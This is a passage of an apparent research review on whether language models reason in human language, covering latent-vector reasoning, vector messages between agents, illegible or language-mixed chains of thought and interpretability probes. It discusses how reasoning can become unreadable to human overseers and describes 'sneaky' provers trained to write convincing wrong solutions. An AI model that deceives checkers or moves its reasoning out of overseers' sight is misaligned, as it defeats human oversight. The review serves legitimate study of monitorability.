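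With 64 attempts per problem, the model solved 46.3% of miniF2F, a set of competition-style problems, while a model trained on tactics alone solved 43.4%. Some of that gain came from practice on its own successful proofs. With 32 attempts, the model with thoughts solved 45.4%, and a control model that had the same kind of practice without thoughts solved 43.0%, a difference of about six of the 244 problems.

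The thoughts also gave the model more tokens to compute with, and a stronger model had written the first of them. A control with dots or formal notes of the same length would have shown how much the English contributed. In one published example, a thought contained a calculation error, but the proof still worked because Lean did the calculation. That suggests the thought was useful as a rough plan rather than as an exact record.

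Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026), in *MathAdv*, tested the effect of giving models advice in English. Their benchmark has 298 Lean problems from 13 areas of undergraduate and graduate mathematics. For some models, they added a hint that named a relevant theorem or strategy. For example, the hint for a problem about how long a random walk takes to reach a boundary might name the optional stopping theorem.

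The hints helped DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1, two general-purpose models, but substantially lowered the scores of two versions of Goedel-Prover, which specializes in Lean, most likely because the specialized models had become bad at using English. When Yuan and colleagues turned suitable problems into ordinary questions with short answers, the Goedel models got 4.9% right and the DeepSeek models got 58.0% and 66.7%. On multiple-choice questions about which theorem to use, the Goedel models scored about 20%, roughly what guessing among five options would give. Their scores may therefore have fallen because they understood the hints poorly, so the drop is little evidence about whether reasoning in English would help a prover that understood it.

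Knowing the right idea is also a different skill from expressing it in Lean. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 66.7% on the questions in English but solved only 5.3% of the formal problems. Many failed proofs began sensibly and then skipped a case or relied on a theorem that isn't in Lean's library. The main evidence that English helps with formal proof is therefore a small improvement in one older system. This makes it plausible that the words help, but the improvement could also have come from the extra computation.

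### What models can do without writing

Another way to measure the value of written reasoning is to forbid it. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks of mathematics, programming, knowledge and other skills, and prevented them from writing any reasoning before their answers. They measured the difficulty of each question by how long it takes a person to solve. For each model, they then fitted a curve of this form:

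P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

P(t) is the model's chance of solving a task that takes a person t minutes, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when t equals h, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

GPT-5.5, the newest model in the test, had a horizon of about three minutes. Since GPT-2 in 2019, the horizon has doubled about every 373 days, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 167 to 691 days. The trend was similar when difficulty was measured by the smallest number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve each question. Without writing out its reasoning, GPT-5.5 could solve questions for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens, and that number has doubled every 437 days.

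In a comparable estimate for software tasks, where models could write out their reasoning, the horizon doubled every 182 days. Over two years, a horizon grows about fourfold if it doubles every 373 days and about sixteenfold if it doubles every 182 days. Ward and colleagues report that the trends diverged after GPT-4 and conclude that most of the progress since then has come from models writing out their reasoning.

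The comparison is approximate because the two estimates use different tasks. The questions also include some factual recall, which needs little reasoning, and a language model estimated many of the human times. But the models may be capable of more than they showed, because they have learned to write at length and a ban on written reasoning is unusual for them.

These results show that models depend heavily on written reasoning for longer tasks, but banning it removes both the words and the extra passes. To find out whether a model needs the words, researchers have to give it another way to make those passes.

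### Replacing written steps with vectors

In ordinary generation, the network produces a vector hₜ at the last position, uses it to pick a token, and takes that token's embedding as the next input. Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, skips the choice of a token and feeds the vector straight back:

next input = hₜ

After a set number of these steps, the model returns to text and writes its answer. It gets the extra passes without having to write each intermediate result as a token.

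A developer can't simply switch a language model to this mode, because it has only learned to continue from token embeddings. Coconut therefore replaces the written steps gradually. For a problem with three steps, training goes through four stages:

1. The model learns to write steps 1, 2 and 3 and then the answer.
2. A vector replaces step 1, and the model learns to write steps 2 and 3 and the answer.
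3. Vectors replace steps 1 and 2, and the model learns to write step 3 and the answer.
4. Vectors replace all three steps, and the model learns to write only the answer.

A vector could have an advantage over a word because it can keep several possible next steps open. Hao and colleagues suggested that this lets the model search several lines of reasoning in parallel. Cui and colleagues found that the vectors do encode several candidates, but that the model drops some before exploring them properly, so it doesn't search systematically.

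They also found that models can often solve problems without their vectors. CODI, a later method, still solved about 30% of GSM8K with no vector steps. That is close to the 28.8% that Fan and colleagues report for a model of the same size trained to answer directly, so only CODI's accuracy above that level can be attributed to the vectors. On a set of logic puzzles, removing the vector steps made almost no difference for most of the methods, apparently because the models had found shortcuts to the answers.

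#### Longer problems

Yerram and colleagues tested vector methods on progressively longer written solutions. These results are for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and the last column gives the best vector method they tested on each task:

| Problems and style of written steps | Average length of written steps | Written steps | Best vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| School problems, bare arithmetic | 27 tokens | 61.9% | 54.0% |
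| School problems, short sentences | 70 tokens | 53.7% | 47.8% |
| School problems, longer solutions by a model | 174 tokens | 44.0% | 35.2% |
| Harder high-school problems (MATH) | 350 tokens | 23.8% | 9.9% |

On short problems, reasoning in vectors is almost nine tenths as accurate as reasoning in written steps, but on MATH it is only about two fifths as accurate. The relative gap on MATH was even larger for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, which scored about 53% with written steps and 14.5% with the best vectors.

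One of these methods averages the embeddings of several tokens into a single vector. It usually produced the right words but got numbers wrong or lost a minus sign, and the error then carried through the rest of the solution. On common-sense questions, where exact symbols matter less, packing more tokens into each vector did little harm. These results suggest that writing helps because a written token, whether a word, a digit or a bracket, is exact, so a later step can copy it without changing it.

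#### Nearly matching words

LOTUS, at 3 billion parameters, does much better than the earlier vector methods. It solves 70.0% of GSM8K, close to the 71.5% for written arithmetic, and averages 63.9% on three other sets of arithmetic problems, against 62.1% for written arithmetic. In a comparison with reasoning written in full sentences, LOTUS solved 68.1% of GSM8K, against 68.4% for full sentences, and its reasoning took 141 milliseconds per problem instead of 964.

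But LOTUS learned from written solutions. During training, each of its vectors had to predict a particular token of a correct solution, and without this requirement its accuracy fell to 63.3%. When Fan and colleagues converted the finished vectors back into tokens, the most likely token was the correct one 70.9% of the time. LOTUS seems to work out something close to a written solution, with all its parts in parallel. It also hasn't been shown to handle long solutions like those in MATH, and Yerram and colleagues warn that results on short, compact steps often don't carry over to such solutions.

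### Vectors between agents

Developers increasingly divide work among several language models that send each other messages, and these messages could also be vectors instead of words. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of 18 such systems, Liu (2026) calculates that one token carries at most 15 to 17 bits, while the vector from which the model produces it has room for more than 40,000. Much of that room may hold nothing useful, and a message can contain many tokens, but text leaves out the alternatives to each token and the probability that the sending model assigned to each alternative.

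Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, built a pair of agents of this kind. The sender writes a plan, but instead of the text, the receiver gets the vectors that the sender's last layer produced while writing it. A small extra network adjusts these vectors, and the receiver then acts on them. Du and colleagues tested the pair in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. These are the success rates on tasks that the agents had not seen in training:

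| Receiver | No message | Written plan | Vectors | Single agent trained on full written plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 44.0% | 47.3% | 57.5% | 50.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 62.2% | 62.4% | 65.4% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 58.4% | 60.8% | 70.9% | 70.8% |

Vectors beat written messages with all three receivers. But a written plan barely helped the 7-billion-parameter receiver, which suggests that this receiver didn't use text well. Vectors had almost no lead over a single agent trained on full written plans for the two larger models. On MATH, vectors scored 36.9% and written messages 34.4%, but the single agent scored 38.4%.

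Du and colleagues also rotated the vectors at random, which destroys most of their meaning. On familiar tasks, this lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from 70.7% to 57.9%, so that model did use the vectors' content. The smallest model fell only from 61.2% to 59.1%, still above the 54.5% it scored with written plans. Some of its improvement over written plans must therefore have come from something other than the information in the vectors.

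In a further experiment, the sender learned to produce as few as eight vectors without writing a plan first. Performance remained competitive, and communication was up to 24 times as fast.

Language has one advantage over vectors even between machines, because any language model can read an English message. Vectors work only if the receiver's internal representations match the sender's or a developer has trained a converter between them. Du and colleagues got a Llama model to use vectors from a Qwen model, but only after training it to do so. Liu recommends vectors for closely connected agents when speed matters and nobody needs to read the messages, and text for communication between organizations or under human oversight.

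### Beyond short problems

*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (October 2026) describes a single model that switches between vectors and text. It reasons in vectors, which a small connecting module feeds back as inputs, and returns to text when it needs to use a tool. The model learns to work with the module through supervised training, then learns when to use each mode through reinforcement learning. Its working memory keeps both the vectors and the text from one turn to the next.

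The design extends reasoning in vectors from school arithmetic to agents that use tools over several turns. The agents still write whenever they act, so it doesn't show that a model can work without words.

Reasoning in vectors has come close to written reasoning on short problems, and sometimes matched it, but hasn't replaced it on the hardest problems. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. According to Bubeck, it used its chain of thought, without a proof checker such as Lean. Nobody has reported a comparable result from a model that reasons only in vectors, though developers have put far more effort and computation into written reasoning.

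All these vector methods also start with a language model that has already learned from text, and several use written solutions to train the vectors. They can show that a trained model doesn't need to reason in words, but not that it could have learned the same skill without text. The small grid-puzzle networks did learn to reason in vectors without any text, but each works only on the kind of puzzle it was trained on.

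## Does keeping reasoning readable cost capability?

Developers can't read a model's reasoning if it reasons in vectors. Written reasoning can also become hard to read when a model is rewarded only for right answers, because that doesn't directly reward readable wording. If readable wording helps the model reason, training for right answers should preserve it, and requiring it shouldn't reduce accuracy. But accuracy should fall if readable wording only helps people follow the reasoning, because requiring it would then add a constraint on the model.

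### Rewarding only the answer

The best-known case is R1-Zero, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek made it by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and simple rules scored the answer and the layout but not the reasoning itself.

The model made several attempts at each question, and the training method compared each attempt's reward, rᵢ, with the rest of the group:

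Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is 1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training then makes the whole text of the right attempts more likely. If those attempts happen to include a Chinese word in the middle of an English sentence, mixing languages that way becomes more likely too, whether or not it helped.

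R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its reasoning was often hard to read and switched between languages, which DeepSeek attributes to a base model trained mostly on Chinese and English. So a model can become much more capable without becoming more readable. But R1-Zero still reasoned in human language, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common during training.

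DeepSeek then built a more readable model, R1. It fine-tuned the pretrained model on thousands of readable examples, applied reinforcement learning again, and followed this with further rounds of both. These scores come from a revised report, which gives R1-Zero a higher AIME score than the original did:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After readable examples | After reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
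| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

The readable examples sharply lowered the mathematics scores at first, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. The final model caught up on AIME but not on the olympiad. The stages also differ in how much training the model had and on what data, so the table alone can't show how much readability reduces capability.

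DeepSeek's test of a language-consistency reward is cleaner. This reward is the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, with and without this reward. Without it, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. The reward prevented this, with comparable results in mathematics and slightly worse results in coding. DeepSeek accepted the slight loss because people prefer output they can read. The reward only covers the choice of language, so reasoning written entirely in English can still be impossible to follow.

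### Which language a model reasons in

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) measured a larger effect in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*. They gave QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, 500 MATH problems in Chinese and in English. It mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to the Chinese versions and 0.6% to the English ones. Some switches were obviously useful. For example, the English word "undefined" is one token with a precise mathematical meaning, while the two Chinese alternatives take two tokens each and are more ambiguous.

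When Li and colleagues blocked English words in the answers to the Chinese problems, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. On questions from the Chinese college entrance examination, the same restriction raised accuracy, so switching languages didn't always help. They also trained a probe to predict which switches would help, and using it to guide the model raised accuracy by 2.92 percentage points.

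Li and colleagues trace language mixing to reinforcement learning on checkable answers. In one model they followed through training, attempts that mixed languages were right more often than single-language attempts at the same problem, so the training method favored them. They also found that R1-Zero mixed languages in 10.9% of its answers to the Chinese problems and R1 in 27.1%, which conflicts with DeepSeek's account. The results may differ because Li and colleagues always took the most likely next token.

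The 5.6-point drop probably overstates how much capability a model loses when its reasoning is kept readable. QwQ had learned to reason with both languages available, and a model trained to reason only in Chinese might have lost less. QwQ also clearly preferred English, so restricting it to Chinese mostly kept it from using its stronger language. It would have lost nothing by keeping its reasoning readable in English.

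Readers of less common languages face a higher price. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, told models to reason and answer in the language of the question, then made the mathematics harder. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model from DeepSeek's own test:

| Language | Reasoning in that language, school level | Reasoning in that language, high-school and university level | Accuracy, school level | Accuracy, high-school and university level |
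|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 97.9% | 1.6% | 47.5% | 50.9% |
| Swahili | 89.9% | 1.9% | 4.5% | 35.7% |
| Telugu | 99.2% | 11.7% | 22.9% | 41.9% |

Accuracy normally falls as problems get harder, but here it rose, apparently because the model switched from the requested language to one it knew better. The two levels contain different problems, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But the harder questions were still in Swahili, and the model understood enough of them to get a third right, so reasoning in Swahili was probably a bigger obstacle on the easy problems than reading it. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also finds that mixing increases with difficulty and is most likely when the question is in neither English nor Chinese.

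The language a model reasons in seems to matter a lot, which suggests that its skill at reasoning in words depends partly on how much text in that language it was trained on. The choice of language should matter little if written reasoning only displayed work the model had done in some other form.

### Reasoning that people can't follow

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, studied 14 reasoning models. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often filled their reasoning with nonsensical phrases, random words and stray foreign characters, then gave clear final answers. This is harder to follow than a mixture of Chinese and English, which a bilingual reader can understand. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Legibility fell as questions got harder and, among models trained in the same way, as models got larger.

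Jose tested whether the odd passages mattered by cutting the reasoning off at a legibility threshold and having the model answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%. This doesn't show that the odd wording itself was useful, because the cut also removed passes through the network and perhaps sensible steps that would have come later.

The R1 result also depended on which company hosted the model. R1's weights are public, so many companies host copies, and a faulty setup can garble the output. In 2026, another researcher repeated the R1 experiment through a different host, using the original code and the same language model as grader. Each run covered 100 GPQA questions without their multiple-choice options, with three attempts at each.

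| R1's results | Original host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Attempts scoring 5 or more for illegibility | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The second host's copy of R1 produced more readable reasoning and more accurate answers. On the questions where the original reasoning had been hardest to read, the original copy got 78% wrong and the second copy 48%. Most of R1's gibberish therefore seems to have come from how the model was hosted. Jose accepted that bad hosting had contaminated the results and that some of the paper's claims no longer had good evidence.

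Hosting can't explain every case, because OpenAI runs its own models and its 2025 reasoning model o3 still wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The word "overshadow" appeared in its reasoning up to 60,000 times as often as in web text. Some researchers suspect that such words help the model reason. Reinforcement learning could gradually give an old word a new meaning, as happens in a person's private notes, and the model could then use the word efficiently even though outsiders wouldn't understand it. Others see the words as a by-product of training, since the reward doesn't favor conventional wording and any habit that accompanies right answers can spread. Both explanations could be partly right. Before its safety training, o3 already used words in unusual senses but did not repeat them in long strings, so at least the repetition is probably useless.

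Shorthand that looks like a new, efficient code may also be an imitation of human notes. DeepSeek penalized long reasoning when it trained a later model, V3.2, and the model shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs" in puzzles about animals. This saves letters but not tokens, because "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two. One passage took 92 tokens with the abbreviations and would have taken 89 with the full words.

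Much of the disagreement comes from using two different baselines. Odd text could be better than no text and still be worse than the readable text the model might have written instead. Only the comparison with readable text shows whether keeping reasoning readable reduces capability, and by how much. Jose came close to making that comparison by drawing 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, and found almost no overall link between legibility and correctness. Legible attempts did better on some questions and worse on others. Bad hosting may also have affected these attempts.

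### Shorthand for models

Text that people struggle to read can still carry information. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, asked models to compress documents for another model, ignoring grammar and freely mixing languages, symbols and emoji. They call the result BabelTele. In one compressed court judgment, "Δ1 lend qual=>Joint liab" means that a property company had lent its business qualification to others and so shared their liability.

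The compressing model did not see the questions readers would later answer, so it couldn't keep only the facts needed to answer them. Zhu and colleagues compared BabelTele with ordinary summaries and with the output of LLMLingua-2, which shortens text by deleting less useful words. In the headline result, BabelTele preserved 99.5% of the original accuracy at 27.9% of the length. Under heavy compression, it generally preserved accuracy better than either alternative.

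To check that BabelTele was hard to read, researchers gave university students and Gemini 3.1 Pro 10 passages with three questions each. The students did worse with BabelTele than with the original text, while Gemini's accuracy stayed high. BabelTele was also far from ordinary prose as measured by a Llama model's perplexity, which was about 10 on the original passages, 11 on summaries and 177 on BabelTele.

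A test of memory for long conversations gives the most direct estimate of what readability costs, because the summaries and the BabelTele versions used almost the same number of tokens:

| Form of the stored conversation | Tokens per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,820 | 64.8% |
| Readable summary | 1,366 | 61.1% |
| BabelTele | 1,382 | 62.5% |

At about half the original length, readability cost about 1.5 points.

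BabelTele doesn't work equally well for every pair of models. Six models kept between 96% and 99.5% of their usual accuracy when they read texts compressed by GPT-5.4, which tends to compress less than the others. With texts compressed by Kimi, they kept only 74% to 81%. Compressed texts can also take more reasoning to read. A DeepSeek model used 473 reasoning tokens per question with the original texts and 2,493 with Kimi's versions.

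These experiments are about storing and passing on information, so they don't show that a model reasons better in shorthand. Fluent prose does seem to be partly for people's benefit, but BabelTele still depends on human writing. A model couldn't read its abbreviations, Chinese characters and logical symbols if it hadn't learned them from human text.

### Training a model to be easy to check

Developers can also reward legibility directly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, an early study from OpenAI, began with a model that they had rewarded only for right answers to school mathematics problems. It was accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to check. They then trained two models in alternation:

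1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is right.
2. A larger model, the prover, learns to write solutions in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns the most for right solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns the most for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The verifier trains on the new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

The sneaky role matters because without it a prover could succeed just by sounding plausible. As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones, so solutions that were legible to a small model were also legible to people.

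The helpful prover ended up more accurate than the model it started from but less accurate than one trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax, and it shrank in later rounds.

The tax may have come from requiring the prover to solve the problem and explain it in the same text. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), one model solves the problem and a second rewrites the solution in a form that a verifier can check. The solutions became easier to follow with no loss of accuracy, although the study did not test this with human readers. The paper also suggests another cause for the original tax: the prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution.

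If this holds up on harder problems, developers can add readability after the problem is solved, as one would expect of an interface. But the solver's reasoning may remain as obscure as before, and the clear version may not describe it accurately.

### Can a weaker model take over?

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured legibility by whether a weaker model can continue a stronger one's reasoning. They gave two small models the first 2% of the steps, then 4%, and so on up to the full reasoning, and had them finish the problem each time. If a(x) is the small models' accuracy after seeing the first x% of the steps, then

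transfer utility = average of a(x) over x = 2, 4, …, 100

Reasoning that skips steps scores low, because the small model can't fill the gaps and stays stuck until near the end. Roytburg and colleagues compared 12 open models on mathematics, science and logic questions. These are seven of them:

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
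| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 |

They report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, and conclude that current training produces reasoning that works for strong models but is hard for weak ones to use. The evidence for a trade-off is weaker than this suggests. The correlation between the overall ranks of the 12 models is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance with so few models. The models also differ in size, data and training, so comparing them can't show how making any one of them more legible would affect its accuracy.

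Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1 show that a model can be accurate and still write reasoning that is easy for other models to continue. Both write thousands of tokens per problem, and longer reasoning generally had higher transfer utility, so part of the tradeoff for legibility may be more computing time instead of lower accuracy. R1's third place also fits the rerun of Jose's experiment, since small models probably could not have made such good use of gibberish.

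Transfer utility has some practical value for oversight. When small models checked math solutions for errors, they raised fewer false alarms about the reasoning of models with high transfer utility. On graduate-level science questions, the link disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues controlled for length, probably because the small models didn't know enough science to check the facts.

### The price so far

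Reinforcement learning on answers added 55 points to R1-Zero's AIME score. In comparisons that held the model fixed and reported figures, more readable text scored less than six points lower, and on some tasks it scored higher. The performance loss that Kirchner and colleagues found is the clearest sign of a trade-off, but the version with a separate translator suggests that much of it is avoidable.

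Readability itself is therefore unlikely to be the source of a model's skill. R1-Zero became far better at mathematics without being readable, and models can use BabelTele that people struggle to read. But keeping reasoning readable reduces capability only slightly, which also counts against the idea that human language only makes a model's reasoning readable to people. If a much better written medium were easy to find, reinforcement learning should have found it, and forcing a model back into ordinary language should have made it much less capable. Instead, models rewarded only for right answers still write mostly in recognizable words, and they seem to do worse in languages they have seen little of.

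A likely explanation is that models reason best in the kind of text they learned from. Human language would then be useful for their reasoning, though not necessarily the best possible medium. All these models had learned from enormous amounts of human text, so they lose little capability by keeping their reasoning readable. A model that had learned to reason from other data might lose far more by reasoning in English.

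The capability lost by keeping reasoning readable could also grow. Most of these measurements come from models released in 2024 and 2025, models mix languages more on harder problems, and the wording can drift further with more reinforcement learning.

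## Is the computation inside a model, or a brain, carried out in words?

Between reading one token and writing the next, a model does a lot of computation that doesn't appear in its written reasoning. That computation might use something like words, or it might use a different format that the last few layers turn into English.

A probe can show that a network's activations contain a piece of information, such as that the input text is in Spanish, but not that the network uses it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares information that is present but unused to a scoreboard, which records a game without affecting it. The evidence that AlphaZero represents human chess concepts comes from probes, so it doesn't show that AlphaZero uses those concepts.

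To show that a model uses the information in its activations, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. For example, if replacing the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" changes the model's answer about a passage, the model was using that information. Interventions can mislead, because a large enough change will disrupt almost any output. A good experiment therefore also includes changes that should not affect the answer, or tasks that the original change should not affect.

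### Concepts shared across languages

Language models use some of the same internal features for grammar in different languages, which suggests that they don't compute in the words of whichever language they are reading. A feature here is a direction in the activations that responds to one property, such as a plural noun. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) compared the features most informative about a grammatical category in different languages and found overlaps of up to 50%. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 of the studied languages that mark it. Intervening on shared features had consistent effects across languages, so the model was using them.

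*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found only 503 shared features among 2 million in a small Llama model. Suppressing those common to all 15 languages in the study worsened the model's predictions by a similar amount in each. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) had already traced multilingual circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

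The shared format can still lean toward one language. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) gave Llama 2 factual questions in Chinese and converted its intermediate activations into the tokens they most resembled. In the middle and upper layers, most of these tokens were English. The mix was similar for questions in other languages, and the study concludes that the model stores facts in its own concept space rather than in the words of any one language.

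Something similar may happen in people. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) used language models' representations of a story to predict brain activity in native speakers of three languages, and found conceptual features common to all three groups. The study suggests that this is partly because people learn their languages in the same world. If so, some of what a model learns from text reflects the world the text describes more than the language it is written in.

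Sharing concepts doesn't make a model equally good in every language. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) cut off models' written reasoning at different points in 11 languages and asked for an answer. If a model was right before the answer appeared in its text, it had probably worked it out internally. This happened much more in languages with plenty of training text, especially English, and nearly disappeared on harder problems. For a 7-billion-parameter model working in English, the study's score for internal reasoning fell from about 0.38 on school mathematics to 0.03 on competition problems.

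### Reading words that a model hasn't written

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked inside Claude models for patterns that make a particular word more likely to appear later.

At every position in the text, a transformer keeps a long vector that each layer reads and adds to. The last layer's version of this vector determines the next token. Call the vector at layer ℓ and position t h(ℓ, t). If a researcher nudges it slightly, the last layer's vectors at that position and at later ones shift slightly too. A Jacobian matrix lists how much each number in the later vector shifts for a small change in each number of the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over a thousand samples of text:

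J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(last, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all samples and all positions t′ ≥ t

To read an activation h at layer ℓ, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual output steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

Here norm rescales the vector, W is the output table, with one row for each token, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The result is a ranked list of the words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write, now or later. This method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Averaging removes effects specific to one sentence and leaves the directions that make a word more likely in general.

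An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J(ℓ) and treats every layer as if it already used the last layer's coordinates. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) compared it with the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens ranked "spiders" first from layer 22 to layer 24. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26.

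The lens assigns each token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. Typically only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once, and together they account for no more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues call this part of the activations the J-space. It carries readable content from about a third of the way through the network until shortly before the end, where the words the model is about to output dominate.

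### Changing Spanish to French

The lens produces lists of words, which by themselves show only that information is present. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers swapped one word's direction for another's. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, (3, 0.5, 2), with the first measuring "Spanish" and the second "French". The swap would change it to (0.5, 3, 2), leaving the third number unchanged. In a real model the directions overlap, so the researchers must first calculate how much of each is present.

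Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 various tasks and a Spanish passage that didn't name its language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read the question.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
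| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway, when it does | Yes | Yes |

The pattern was much the same across eight passages. The lens showed the language's name about equally often in every kind of task, but the swap showed that only naming the language and reasoning about it depended on this representation. The model must have used another representation of Spanish to continue the passage.

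A test with line lengths gave a similar result. Claude can wrap text at the correct column, which requires tracking how many characters are in a line, but no numbers appeared in the lens while it did so. When the researchers asked for the length of a 46-character line, numbers appeared, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to 65. The swap also changed Claude's answer from F to S when it was asked only for the first letter of the count, but it had no effect on where Claude broke lines.

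#### Hidden steps

The model must identify the spider before it can complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal appeared in the prompt or the answer. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

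Swapping the middle step, the animal, worked about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model works out the animal first. This makes it less likely that the direction for "spider" contains a trace of "8" and that swapping it changes the answer directly.

The model could also use one representation for several purposes. Replacing its representation of "France" with that of "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps like this succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling their strength raised this to 101. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

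These experiments all use directions selected with the lens, so Gurnee and colleagues also built representations of hidden steps by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same step. They split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it redirected the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space directions fixed. This is their strongest evidence that the word-linked part of a representation has most of the effect on the answer.

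### Removing the words

The researchers next removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, across a range of layers, and tested Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks. They left alone any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply deleting the answer.

| Tasks | Result of the removal |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging grammar | Scores stayed at or near normal |
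| Multi-hop reasoning, translation, summarization, analogies, trivia, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets | Scores fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5 |
| School mathematics with written steps | Scores held up much better than on the same problems without written steps |

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model needs the J-space for flexible reasoning but not for routine processing. The first two groups also differ in the kind of answer they required. Most of the tasks that survived let the model choose an option or copy from the passage, while those that suffered required it to produce its own words. The safeguard protected the next word but not words the model was planning to use later. Some of the damage to translations and sonnets may therefore reflect lost vocabulary rather than lost reasoning.

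The mathematics result is easier to interpret because the problems were the same in both conditions. When the model can read back written steps, it has less to hold in its activations. Written words and the word-linked directions inside the network seem partly interchangeable.

### Training what a model would say

If a model reasons with representations of things it could say, changing what it would say should change what it does. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by training Haiku 4.5 to give different answers to a question that did not appear in the later tests.

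The researchers took 10,000 tasks, let the model work on each for a while, and then interrupted it with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote its reply with excerpts from Anthropic's ethical principles in its context. The researchers then trained it to produce the same reply without the excerpts. They did not train it on how to carry out the tasks.

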